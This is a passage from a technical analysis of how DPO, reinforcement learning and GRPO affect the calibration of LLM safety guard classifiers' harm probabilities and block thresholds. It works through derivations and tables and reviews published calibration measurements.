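For a guard that answers only "safe" or "unsafe", let L be its log-odds of "unsafe" and L_ref the reference model's log-odds for the same text. The gain in log-probability over the reference model for "unsafe" minus the gain for "safe" is L − L_ref, so the DPO loss is −log σ(β(L − L_ref)) when an annotator prefers "unsafe" and −log σ(−β(L − L_ref)) when an annotator prefers "safe".

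If a share q of annotators call the text harmful, the expected loss is

−q · log σ(β(L − L_ref)) − (1 − q) · log(1 − σ(β(L − L_ref))).

This is the ordinary log loss of a forecaster whose stated probability is σ(β(L − L_ref)). As in SFT, the optimum matches the label frequency, so σ(β(L − L_ref)) = q, or

L = L_ref + (1/β) · log(q / (1 − q)).

The result is a special case of a formula for answers of any length, which *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) gives in its review of DPO. The optimal model's probability for each answer is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. For a guard, the difference in reward between the two verdicts is the log-odds of q.

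Suppose SFT has produced a calibrated reference model, so that L_ref equals the log-odds of q. DPO then multiplies the log-odds by 1 + 1/β, because the reference already reflects the annotators' judgments and DPO adds the same evidence again, weighted by 1/β.

With β = 0.1, the multiplier is 11. A text that 70 percent of annotators call harmful has log-odds of 0.85, which become 9.32, giving a harm probability of 0.9999. For the question about picking the lock on a shed, the probability drops from 0.23 to about 0.000002, far below the threshold of 0.048 that suits a cost ratio of 20.

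| Beta | Multiplier | Reported score if q = 0.7 | True probability at which a threshold of 0.048 acts | Cost ratio it then suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.9999 | 0.43 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 1 (to 37 decimal places) | 0.49 | 1.03 |

At β = 0.1, setting the threshold to 0.048 gives nearly the same decisions as leaving it at 0.5. To block at a true probability of 0.048, an operator would have to set the threshold to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

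High scores can also tie, because in 32-bit arithmetic a computed harm probability rounds to exactly 1 once the log-odds pass about 16.6. With β = 0.1, this happens to every text with q above about 0.82. Operators can avoid these ties by storing the log-odds instead of the probability.

The formula also shows that stretching the log-odds can't have produced the F1 gains, because it doesn't change any verdicts at a threshold of 0.5. DPO applied to a perfectly calibrated reference would therefore change no verdicts at that threshold. If the guards improved, they either learned something about q that their references had missed or corrected a general bias towards one verdict.

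### Getting the probability back

If the reference was calibrated and training reached the optimum, dividing the log-odds by 1 + 1/β restores the right probabilities exactly. This division is called temperature scaling, and for β = 0.1 the temperature is 11. In the example, 9.32 / 11 = 0.85, which is a probability of 0.7. (In practice an operator would fit the temperature to labelled data instead of taking it from the formula.)

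The other way uses the reference model. At the optimum, σ(β(L − L_ref)) equals q, so an operator who runs both models on a text can subtract the reference model's log-odds from the guard's, multiply by beta and convert the result to a probability. Here (9.32 − 0.85) × 0.1 = 0.85, which again gives 0.7. DPO trains this probability, which should match the annotators, but the guard outputs a different one.

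The second method works even if the reference was badly calibrated. Suppose the reference gives a text a harm probability of 0.5, but only 20 percent of annotators call it harmful. With β = 0.1, DPO moves the log-odds from 0 to −13.86. Subtracting the reference's log-odds and multiplying by 0.1 gives −1.39, which is a probability of 0.2 and matches the annotators. Dividing by a temperature of 11 instead gives −1.26, a probability of 0.22.

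The temperature comes so close because dividing the log-odds by 1 + 1/β gives a weighted average of the reference model's log-odds, with weight β / (1 + β), and the annotators' log-odds, with weight 1 / (1 + β). At β = 0.1, the reference model's weight is one eleventh, so its errors have little effect. At β = 1, its weight is one half, and the same text would come out at 0.33.

Both methods have practical drawbacks. The second needs the reference checkpoint and the value of beta, which an outside operator may not have, and it requires running two models on every text. If the reference was well calibrated, its score already gives q, so the extra work helps only where the guard learned something new from DPO.

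A second round of DPO complicates both methods. GuardTrace-VL's second round used the first-round model as its reference, so at the optimum each round would add its own multiple of the annotators' log-odds. Two rounds with β = 0.1 would multiply a calibrated starting model's log-odds by 21. A temperature of 11 would then be too small, and the subtraction would have to use the first-round model instead of the original SFT model.

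### When each text has one fixed label

The derivation gives a finite result only if annotators disagree. Most guard datasets have a single final label for each text, so q is 1 or 0 and its log-odds are infinite. Fisch and colleagues prove that when no answer appears in more than one preference pair and the model can adjust each answer's probability freely, every optimum has infinite odds in favour of the chosen answer, whatever the value of beta. A larger beta can only slow the drift towards infinite odds. They consider these conditions close to normal practice, because preference datasets have one or a few annotations per example and models have billions of parameters.

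The DPO data for GuardTrace-VL lost the information that would have kept the optimum finite. Three models voted on each item, and the first DPO round used the items with a 2:1 split. If the majority's verdict had been preferred in two thirds of the pairs and the minority's in one third, the optimal shift would have been 0.69/β, or 6.9 for β = 0.1, which is large but finite. Xiang and colleagues preferred the majority's verdict in every pair, so the loss is the same as if the votes had been unanimous.

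SFT on fixed labels has no finite optimum either, since log loss on a single label keeps falling as the probability of that label approaches 1. The two methods differ in how far the log-odds must move before the loss levels off. Under SFT, an item's loss falls to 0.1 when the log-odds of the right verdict reach 2.25, a probability of 0.90. Under DPO with β = 0.1, the log-odds must rise 22.5 above the reference model's to reach the same loss.

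The DPO loss also doesn't depend on how confident the reference already was. Every item starts with the same loss, log 2, or 0.69, even if the reference gave the right verdict a probability of 0.99. For such an item, the gradient of the SFT loss with respect to the log-odds has size 1 − p = 0.01. For a harmful text, the DPO gradient has size β(1 − σ(β(L − L_ref))), which starts at β/2 = 0.05. After the log-odds have risen by 10, the DPO gradient is still 0.027, while the SFT gradient is less than 0.000001.

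In practice, the final score depends largely on when training stops. GuardReasoner's 8B model trained for fewer than 120 updates (two passes over 15,000 pairs in batches of 256) at a tenth of the SFT learning rate. GuardTrace-VL's first DPO round took about 310 updates at half the SFT learning rate, and its second took about 60. Runs this short may stop well before the log-odds approach the values in the table, so an operator can't work out from beta alone how overconfident a particular guard is.

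GuardReasoner's added SFT loss could make an even bigger difference. With an SFT loss of weight w in the mix, the one-word optimum satisfies

w · (p − q) = β · (q − σ(β(L − L_ref))).

The right-hand side is at most β in absolute value, so p stays within β/w of q. With GuardReasoner's settings, β = 0.01 and w = 2, the gap is at most half a percentage point. For a text with q = 0.7 and a calibrated reference, p would end at 0.701, whereas DPO alone would take it to 1. A small β makes the DPO optimum extreme, but it also makes the DPO gradient weak, so even a modest SFT loss can outweigh it.

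The bound assumes that both losses sum the log-probabilities of all tokens, but training programs often average the SFT loss over the length of the output. GuardReasoner's 8B model writes about 260 tokens per item, so averaging would cut the effective weight on the verdict token to 2/260, or about 0.008. The verdict probability for the same text would then end at about 0.95. Developers who rely on an SFT loss to protect calibration should check whether their software sums or averages it.

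Fisch and colleagues propose a different fix for the infinite optimum. They train a separate reward model on the preferences, then use a squared-error loss to train the language model so that its gains, multiplied by β, match the differences in reward. For a one-word guard, the log-odds would then settle at a finite value. The factor 1/β would still stretch the raw harm probability as much as before, but σ(β(L − L_ref)) would equal the reward model's estimate of q.

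### Training on hard items

GuardReasoner and DT-Guard both select items on which the guard gives different verdicts from one sample to the next. But a calibrated guard should do exactly that on ambiguous texts. If a text's harm probability really is 0.3, three sampled verdicts will disagree 63 percent of the time. The DT-Guard paper describes its DPO stage as "preference calibration", by which it means making the guard pick the right verdict more consistently. For the threshold, this is close to the opposite of calibration, because a guard that always gives the same verdict has a probability near 0 or 1. (DT-Guard does keep some ambiguity in a third label, "borderline", which makes up 5.5 percent of its training data.)

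Selecting mixed items also concentrates training around a harm probability of 0.5. With three samples, the chance of a mixed result is 3p(1 − p), which is 75 percent at p = 0.5 but 14 percent at p = 0.048. An operator with a low threshold cares most about texts near the lower probability, and most of those never enter the DPO set. The effect of DPO on the scores of these excluded texts depends on how the training generalises.

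Selecting items with mixed verdicts doesn't by itself distort the label frequencies, because whether the verdicts are mixed depends on the guard's own probability and not on the label. GuardReasoner's extra weight for harder items does. When texts have a calibrated harm probability of 0.2, most sampled verdicts on the harmful ones are wrong, so their weight can be as high as 1.2, while the weight of the harmless ones can be as low as 0.8. At those extremes, the effective share of harmful labels rises from 0.20 to 0.27. This reduces overconfidence by moving q towards 0.5, but only by 0.41 in log-odds. With β = 0.01, DPO would still multiply the remaining log-odds by 100.

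DT-Guard's second SFT stage has a similar side effect. It repeats items that the guard got wrong three times out of three, which makes texts with surprising labels more common in the training data than in the original corpus. SFT fits the guard's probabilities to the label frequencies in its training data, so the guard learns to assign too much probability to surprising labels. The reference model may therefore be miscalibrated before DPO starts, and is probably underconfident if so.

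### Pairs of long outputs

In all four guards, each output in a DPO pair is a written analysis followed by a verdict. The loss compares the total log-probabilities of the two outputs, regardless of where in the text a gap arises. For a pair of 260-token outputs, a gap of 22.5 could come entirely from the verdict tokens, or from a change of about 0.04 at each of the 520 tokens. In the second case, the verdict probability after a given piece of reasoning would hardly change.

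If a correct output is always preferred to an incorrect one, whatever their reasoning, the reward depends only on the verdict. At the exact optimum, the one-word log-odds formula then applies to the guard's total probability of reaching "unsafe", summed over all outputs that end in that verdict. An operator can't read this probability off a single output and would have to estimate it by sampling many. The derivation applies less directly to DT-Guard, which trains on pairs with reasoning but answers without any. Its F1 rose when it answered this way, so some of what it learned carried over, but the derivation doesn't show how much of the confidence did.

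Long outputs also allow DPO to make the chosen output less likely. In *MaPPO*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example with a simple arithmetic question and two correct answers that differ only in wording. DPO lowered the log-probability of the preferred answer from −14.3 to −121.5 and that of the other answer from −43.4 to −443.2. The gap between them grew from 29.1 to 321.7, and the loss rewards only the gap. In *Cal-DPO*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) observed the same pattern over a whole training run of a 7-billion-parameter chat model.

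Much of the lost probability tends to go to the output that was already most likely. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It comes from the softmax function. When a training step lowers one token's probability, the logits of all the other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities. The most likely token therefore gains the most, and less likely ones can lose probability even though the training never targeted them.

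For example, suppose a guard with three labels has written an analysis, and its next-token probabilities are 0.70 for "safe", 0.25 for "unsafe" and 0.05 for "borderline". The output ends in "borderline" and is the rejected one in its pair, so training lowers that label's probability. One step of size 1 on the logits changes the probabilities to 0.81 for "safe", 0.18 for "unsafe" and 0.01 for "borderline". The harm probability, renormalised over "safe" and "unsafe", drops from 0.26 to 0.19, although the pair contained no evidence that the text was safe rather than unsafe.

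A guard trained on one-word verdicts is much less exposed to this problem. Both verdicts compete at the same position, so each DPO step raises the chosen word's logit by as much as it lowers the rejected word's. The chosen word can only become more likely, at least until updates for other texts interfere. With long outputs, the rejected label follows the rejected analysis, so DPO lowers its logit there without a matching increase in the chosen label's logit.

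Operators can check for this problem by adding up the raw probabilities of the verdict tokens before renormalising. In the shed example, the total was 0.91. If the total falls to a few percent after DPO, the harm probability is a ratio of two small numbers, and a program that retrieves only the 20 most likely tokens may not find both verdict tokens.

Lan and colleagues' remedy is to weaken the push against the rejected answer when a reward model rates the two answers as nearly equal. In their example, the preferred answer ended with a log-probability of −10.4, slightly higher than before training. But the rejected answer still fell to −321.1, leaving a gap of 310.7, almost as large as under DPO. Log-odds depend on this gap, so the method would do little for a guard's calibration if the guard's verdicts behaved the same way.

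### Calibrated rewards are not calibrated probabilities

Xiao and colleagues designed Cal-DPO (calibrated direct preference optimization) to stop chosen answers from becoming less likely. They call a model calibrated if each answer's gain in log-probability over the reference model equals its true reward divided by beta. They acknowledge that this differs from the usual meaning of calibration in work on language models, so Cal-DPO does not directly address the problems described above.

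The two meanings of calibration conflict for a guard. If the true difference in reward between "unsafe" and "safe" is the log-odds of q, a model that meets Xiao and colleagues' definition has log-odds of L_ref + (1/β) · log(q / (1 − q)), which is also the DPO optimum. With β = 0.1 and a calibrated reference, a guard could have perfectly calibrated rewards and still give "unsafe" a probability of 0.9999 for a text that 70 percent of annotators call harmful.

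True rewards are rarely available, so Xiao and colleagues usually substitute fixed ones, 1/2 for the chosen answer and −1/2 for the rejected one. Training then adds a squared penalty that pulls the chosen answer's gain towards 1/(2β) and the rejected answer's towards −1/(2β). This prevents the log-odds from growing without limit. With β = 0.1, the targets are 5 and −5, so the rejected verdict should become about 148 times less likely. If the reference gave it a probability of 0.3, it would end near 0.002. The chosen verdict can't reach its target, because a probability of 0.7 can't grow 148-fold, but it would still end near 0.998. The targets are the same for every pair, whether three labellers split 2:1 on the text or all agreed.

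## What reinforcement learning on verdicts does to the probability

Reinforcement learning (RL) on verdicts rewards the guard when its verdict matches a known label, whereas RLHF uses a reward model trained on human comparisons. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the two methods share one objective and differ only in the source of the reward. That difference changes the harm probability that the trained guard assigns to texts on which labellers disagree.

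### How developers reward verdicts

In *GuardReasoner-VL*, Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a guard for text and images that reasons before it judges the user's prompt and the chatbot's response. After supervised fine-tuning on 123,000 examples, they switched to reinforcement learning. Each correct verdict scores half a point, and an answer in the wrong format scores nothing. They then subtract 1, so that a fully correct answer scores 0, and divide by the square of the reasoning's length (scaled between 0 and 1, with a cap). A short wrong answer is therefore penalized more than a long wrong one, which encourages longer reasoning on texts the guard misjudges.

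In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta gave equal weight in the reward to the verdict, format, reasoning length and reasoning quality, which a judge model or human annotators graded. When they rewarded little besides the final label, the reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The guard in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) receives a reward of 1 if a judge model accepts its label and explanation together, because a reward based on keyword matching can give a high score to an explanation that contradicts its own label. OpenAI rewarded its internal guard, Safety Reasoner, for matching human experts' correct judgments, according to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).

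RL is appealing because it needs few labels. On Meta's moderation tasks, RL with a few hundred examples often matched or beat SFT with tens of thousands.

The choice of examples can distort the label frequencies, though. Liu, Zhai and colleagues ran their fine-tuned guard four times on every item and kept the items it got wrong every time. If the guard is calibrated, this nearly reverses the label frequencies on ambiguous texts. Among texts with a harm probability of 0.2, the guard misjudges a harmful one four times in a row with probability 0.8⁴ = 0.41, and a harmless one with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. The harmful share of the selected texts is then 98 percent rather than 20 percent. Liu, Zhai and colleagues also joined items together and labelled the result harmful if any part was, which makes harmful labels even more common. The joined items differ from ordinary traffic, so the effect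 on ordinary texts depends on how the training generalises.

*GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes a safer rule, which keeps only items that received both right and wrong answers. As in GuardReasoner's DPO stage, this selection doesn't by itself distort the label frequencies. At Meta, training on 61 such items gave an AUPRC of 0.90, compared with 0.85 for training on all 677.

### The optimum for a one-word verdict

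Suppose a guard earns 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. If a share q of a text's labels are "unsafe", that verdict earns q on average and "safe" earns 1 − q. Training maximises

expected reward − β · KL(guard, reference),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the guard's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that the solution is the same formula that governs DPO: the reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled. For two verdicts, this gives

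L = L_ref + (2q − 1)/β.

With q = 0.7 and β = 0.05, the log-odds rise by 0.4/0.05 = 8, from 0.85 for a calibrated reference to 8.85 for the guard. The harm probability rises from 0.7 to 0.99986. For the question about picking the lock on a shed, the log-odds fall from −1.2 to −12.0, and the harm probability from 0.23 to 0.000006.

An ideal reward model trained on comparisons would replace 2q − 1 with log(q / (1 − q)), which gives the DPO optimum again. At the same β, the resulting shift in log-odds is at least twice as large and grows without limit as the labels become unanimous, whereas a reward for correct verdicts can't shift the log-odds by more than 1/β.

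The next table assumes a calibrated reference and shows what happens when an operator sets the threshold at 0.048, the right value for a cost ratio of 20.

| Beta | Reported score if q = 0.7 | True probability at which a threshold of 0.048 acts | Cost ratio it then suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.992 | 0.38 | 1.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.99986 | 0.43 | 1.3 |
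| 0.01 | 1 (to 17 decimal places) | 0.485 | 1.06 |

An operator who has the reference model can still recover q at the optimum by subtracting L_ref from L, multiplying by beta, adding 1 and halving the result. Temperature scaling exactly undoes DPO on a calibrated reference, but it works badly here because the shift isn't proportional to the original log-odds. With β = 0.05, a temperature of 10.4 returns log-odds of 8.85 to 0.85, but it also turns a true probability of 0.048 into a score of 0.12. A threshold of 0.048 on the rescaled scores would block every text with a true harm probability above about one in 80,000.

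### Training without a penalty

Many developers leave the penalty out. Liu, Zhai and colleagues dropped it to give the guard more freedom, and Liu, Lu and colleagues set beta to 0 because their moderation models then performed better. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, also removed it when they trained models on moderation prompts with a reward of exactly 1 or 0. The objectives in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, *DynaGuard* (2025) and *ProGuard* (2025) keep it. (ProGuard skips SFT, so its training starts from a model that has not learned harm frequencies from labelled examples.)

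As beta goes to zero, the optimal harm probability becomes a step function, equal to 1 for every text with q above one half and 0 for every text with q below it. This happens because always giving the more common label maximizes the average reward. If 70 percent of labels are "unsafe", a calibrated guard that outputs "unsafe" 70 percent of the time gets an average reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while a guard that always outputs "unsafe" gets 0.7.

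The score then shows only whether a text's harm probability is above or below one half, but an operator with a low threshold needs to distinguish between probabilities below one half. Take 1,000 texts with a harm probability of 0.2 and 9,000 with a harm probability of 0.001. If a miss counts as a loss of 20 and a wrongful block as a loss of 1, the operator should block the 1,000 riskier texts and allow the rest, for an expected loss of 980. But the step function gives all 10,000 texts a score of 0, and recalibration can't separate tied scores. Any threshold above 0 allows them all, for an expected loss of 4,180, and a threshold of 0 blocks them all, for an expected loss of 9,791.

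With a positive β, the ranking is preserved in principle. At β = 0.05, a threshold of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ would block at a true probability of 0.048.

Even without a penalty, a real guard may not reach the step. For a one-word verdict, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds is (2q − 1) · p(1 − p), which shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. Training that stops early can therefore leave useful differences between scores, but an operator would have to test the guard on labelled texts to find them.

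### Building the costs into the reward

A developer can move the step by penalising the two errors differently. Suppose a miss earns −c_FN, a wrongful block earns −c_FP, and correct verdicts earn 0. The optimum becomes

L = L_ref + (q · c_FN − (1 − q) · c_FP) / β.

The shift is zero when q = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN), which is the block threshold from Elkan's rule. With c_FN = 20 and c_FP = 1, the step moves from 0.5 to 0.048, and as beta goes to zero the guard's printed verdict becomes the right decision. At a positive beta, the operator should keep the numerical threshold at 0.048. The decisions are then right for any beta, because a calibrated reference already gives the right score at that point and the reward doesn't change it.

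The guard is then tied to one cost ratio. If the operator decides that a miss is as bad as 100 wrongful blocks and lowers the threshold to 0.0099, then with β = 0.05 the true probability at which the guard blocks falls only from 0.048 to 0.044, which suits a cost ratio of 22. The correct threshold would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹. With no penalty, no threshold works and the developer has to retrain.

Guards that read the policy from the prompt partly solve this problem. OpenAI often starts with stricter policies when it releases a model and adjusts them later without retraining Safety Reasoner. However, rewriting the policy changes which texts count as harmful, and no formula converts a cost ratio into policy wording.

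Rewards for correct decisions also affect the ratio. *SA-DRL* (2026) describes a ransomware detector with a penalty of 2 for a miss and 0.5 for a false alarm, a ratio of four to one. Each error also forfeits the reward for a correct classification, which lowers the effective ratio to about two to one, according to the paper. This raises the threshold from one fifth to one third.

### What GRPO adds

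All the guards above whose training algorithm is public use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each text, the guard samples a group of answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and, in the standard version, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers that answer's probability.

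If p is the guard's probability of giving the right verdict, the standard deviation of a 1-or-0 reward is √(p(1 − p)). This gets smaller as the guard becomes more certain, so dividing by it makes the gradient larger, by a factor of about ten at p = 0.99.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, showed that when developers keep the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the optimal log-odds of the right verdict in each round equal the reference's log-odds plus 1/(βσ). Here β is the penalty's weight and σ is the standard deviation of the previous round's rewards. For a text with one fixed label, a reference that gives the right verdict a probability of 0.7, and a mild β of 1, the probability would settle at 0.86 without the division by σ, but with it successive rounds give 0.95, 0.996 and 0.99999997.

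Dividing by the group's standard deviation also cancels any difference in penalties between harmful and harmless texts. Suppose a guard gives two right and two wrong answers to a harmful text, with a penalty of 20 for a miss. The rewards are 0, 0, −20 and −20, their standard deviation is 10, and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. For a harmless text with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the rewards are 0, 0, −1 and −1, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are the same. Because all the answers in a group are scored against the same label, the penalty ratio disappears and the step returns to one half. To keep the ratio, a developer has to drop the division or use a standard deviation computed over many texts.

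Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026) took the latter course in *MedGuardBench*. Their guards classify a prescription as safe or unsafe for a particular patient. The reward covers the verdict and 17 risk categories, with the largest penalty for missing an unsafe case. They divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. They applied the same reward to many fine-tuned models, four of which appear here.

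| Starting model | Recall after SFT | Recall after RL | False-positive rate after SFT | False-positive rate after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 98.4% | 95.5% | 24.6% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 96.3% | 98.9% | 23.1% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 96.3% | 98.4% | 16.9% | 28.3% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 95.3% | 98.4% | 15.4% | 40.1% |

Three of the four models had fewer misses and more false alarms, as expected, but the size of the shift varied widely. Qwen3-4B moved in the opposite direction. The size of a penalty is therefore a poor guide to the finished guard's error rates. If 1 percent of prescriptions were unsafe, the shift in Qwen3Guard-8B's errors would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than about 500 times as harmful as a false alarm.

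### Whether a different normalisation helps

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested GRPO on inherently uncertain outcomes. Their models answer with a probability, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so forecasting the true probability gives the highest average reward. In a simulation with 20 categories of yes-or-no questions, standard GRPO still drove the forecasts to 0.01 or 0.99, the most extreme values available. The ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict the results of gene experiments, the ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, while accuracy was almost the same.

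For example, suppose the true probability is 0.7 and half of a group's forecasts are 0.7 and half are 0.9. The 0.9 forecast scores 0.25 higher than the 0.7 forecast if the event happens and 1.10 lower if it doesn't, so on average it scores lower by 0.15 (0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 1.10 = −0.15). Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores removes the extra penalty for being confidently wrong, because the gap becomes 2 in both cases. The 0.9 forecast then scores higher on average, by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8.

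PPO and another algorithm without the division also gave well-calibrated forecasts, so the problem is the division, not RL itself. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes removing the division from a forecasting model's training for the same reason. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to questions with more than two outcomes. They found that the division can also flatten the forecasts or shift probability between outcomes, but that it does not harm the target if the rewards vary equally under every outcome.

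A guard with a 1-or-0 reward meets that last condition. The standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) whether the label is "safe" or "unsafe", so the division speeds up the move towards certainty but doesn't cause it. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) supports this by showing that GRPO on such rewards maximises a steadily increasing function of the probability of a correct answer, so the most rewarding policy is still to give the likelier verdict every time. Removing the division or switching to PPO would therefore leave the step at one half. Bereket and Leskovec's models became calibrated without the division because their reward already favoured honest probabilities, which a reward for correct verdicts doesn't do.

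## Measured calibration after supervised, DPO and reinforcement training

How far DPO and RL push verdict probabilities towards 0 and 1 has to be measured. The best-controlled measurements come from a general chat model, and the evidence on guards is less direct.

### One model trained three ways

Xie and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter chat model, one each with SFT, DPO and GRPO. All three were trained on the same 35,000 examples from seven tasks, none about safety. Four are classification tasks: yes-or-no questions about a passage, news topics, commonsense questions and sentence completion. For these, the confidence is the renormalised probability of the chosen label, as it is for a guard. The other three are school mathematics, trivia with supporting documents and trivia without them. For these, the model outputs an answer and then a verdict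 on whether it is correct, and the confidence is the probability of "Yes".

For DPO, Xie and colleagues set beta to 0.05 and used a random wrong label as the rejected answer in the classification tasks. For GRPO, they gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a very weak penalty for diverging from the reference model. Each run took 1,600 steps, but the DPO run covered half as many examples as the SFT run and used half the learning rate.

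| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC for spotting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 16.3% | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 3.4% | 0.879 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 11.7% | 0.785 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 13.5% | 0.809 |

SFT clearly gave the best calibration, but DPO and GRPO also lowered the ECE. Qwen3's developers had already finished its training with GRPO, so the experiment began with an overconfident model. The results are therefore stronger evidence that SFT repairs calibration than that DPO destroys it. Guard developers usually apply SFT first and then DPO, an order Xie and colleagues didn't test.

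They attribute the lower ECE after DPO and GRPO to higher accuracy. Their detailed results on the four classification tasks support this. The average confidence on those tasks works out as follows.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.0% | 98.5% |
| After SFT | 88.7% | 88.2% |
| After DPO | 87.5% | 99.4% |
| After GRPO | 85.5% | 99.4% |

DPO and GRPO made the model slightly more confident, which is the predicted direction. Confidence had little room to rise because it started at 98.5 percent. The ECE fell only because accuracy rose faster than confidence.

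DPO also damaged the ranking on the yes-or-no task, which is the closest to a guard's task. The model got 0.3 percent of its most confident tenth of answers wrong before training, 0.6 percent after SFT or GRPO, and 4.9 percent after DPO. Across the eight most confident tenths, accuracy after DPO stayed between 92 and 96 percent with no clear trend, and the confidence in all eight rounds to 1.000. Some of this damage may come from how Xie and colleagues read the scores. If DPO pushed the losing label out of the 20 tokens they retrieved, the confidence became exactly 1, so those answers tied. An operator with access to the full logits might still be able to rank them usefully.

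Average AUROC fell after DPO entirely because of the mathematics task, where it dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tasks stayed at 0.81. The drop is less of a concern for guard models because the rejected solution in each mathematics pair was an empty string, which guard developers would have no reason to use.

Xie and colleagues also measured four other chat models as released. On the classification tasks, ECE averaged 4 percent for GLM-4 9B and 25 percent for Gemma 3 4B. The researchers note that nearly all modern language models end their training with RL. If GLM-4 did too, ending with RL doesn't by itself determine how overconfident a model will be.

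### What happens when someone moves the threshold

In a second experiment, the model answered trivia questions. Whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, software retrieved documents and the model tried again. Raising the threshold should therefore cause more retrieval.

| Threshold | Questions with retrieval, before training | Questions with retrieval, after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.0% | 1.6% |
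| 0.7 | 29.0% | 57.6% |
| 0.9 | 30.6% | 83.5% |

Before SFT, the threshold gave little control. After SFT, it covered most of the range, and at 0.7 the system gained 18.75 of the 19.75 percentage points of accuracy available from retrieving every time.

Xie and colleagues didn't repeat the test on the DPO and GRPO models, but their confidence figures allow an estimate for DPO. When the DPO model's trivia answers are sorted by confidence into ten equal groups, the average confidence rounds to 0.000 in each of the lowest four groups and 1.000 in each of the highest five. Any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 would therefore have triggered retrieval for roughly 40 to 50 percent of questions.

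Confidence scores that look identical when rounded can still contain useful differences. Before training, the six most confident tenths of the trivia answers all had scores that round to 1.000, but accuracy rose steadily from 45 percent in the lowest of these tenths to 94 percent in the highest. With labelled answers and unrounded scores, an operator could have set thresholds extremely close to 1 and controlled retrieval fairly well. SFT spread the scores out and also ranked the answers better. The SFT model gained 8.3 points of accuracy with retrieval for 19.4 percent of questions, while the original model gained 7.9 points with retrieval for 21.5 percent.

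*UniGuard* (2026) describes a similar test on a guard with 0.6 billion parameters. Its developers tuned a confidence threshold on development data so that the guard would decide at least 80 percent of cases and leave the rest to human reviewers or a stronger model. On three test sets, a version trained with a calibration penalty decided about three quarters of the cases, while a version trained without it decided only about two fifths. An operator using the second version who had planned to send 20 percent of cases for review would have had to send about 60 percent. The test didn't involve DPO, but it shows that a threshold tuned on one set of texts can fail on another when the scores are poorly calibrated.

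### Other preference-tuned chat models

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025; a different team from Cal-DPO's) measured the calibration of four chat models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set mixes general knowledge, medicine and elementary science, and the other covers only school science.

| Model | Accuracy, mixed set | ECE, mixed set | Accuracy, school science | ECE, school science |
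|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 62.3% | 19.5% | 78.1% | 12.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 43.4% | 14.2% | 52.3% | 8.5% |
| Olmo 2-7B | 62.1% | 15.6% | 66.4% | 13.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.3% | 20.1% | 75.7% | 13.2% |

Xiao and colleagues attribute the poor calibration of preference-tuned models to "preference collapse", in which a tuned model favours the chosen answer more strongly than the human annotators did. The DPO formula predicts the same effect. They argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model favours one option whether or not it is right.

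Xiao and colleagues picked the four models for their poor calibration, and left out Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B partly because it was decently calibrated in their tests. The table therefore shows that preference-tuned models can be badly overconfident, but not how common this is.

Vicuna may not be preference-tuned. Xiao and colleagues list it as trained with RLHF, but their appendix describes it as Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 user-shared conversations, which is SFT. If the appendix is right, a model without preference tuning had an ECE of 14.2 percent, not far below Olmo's. This needn't contradict Xie and colleagues, whose SFT run used correct answers to the same kinds of question as the test. Imitating conversations doesn't give a model that practice in matching its probabilities to the right answers.

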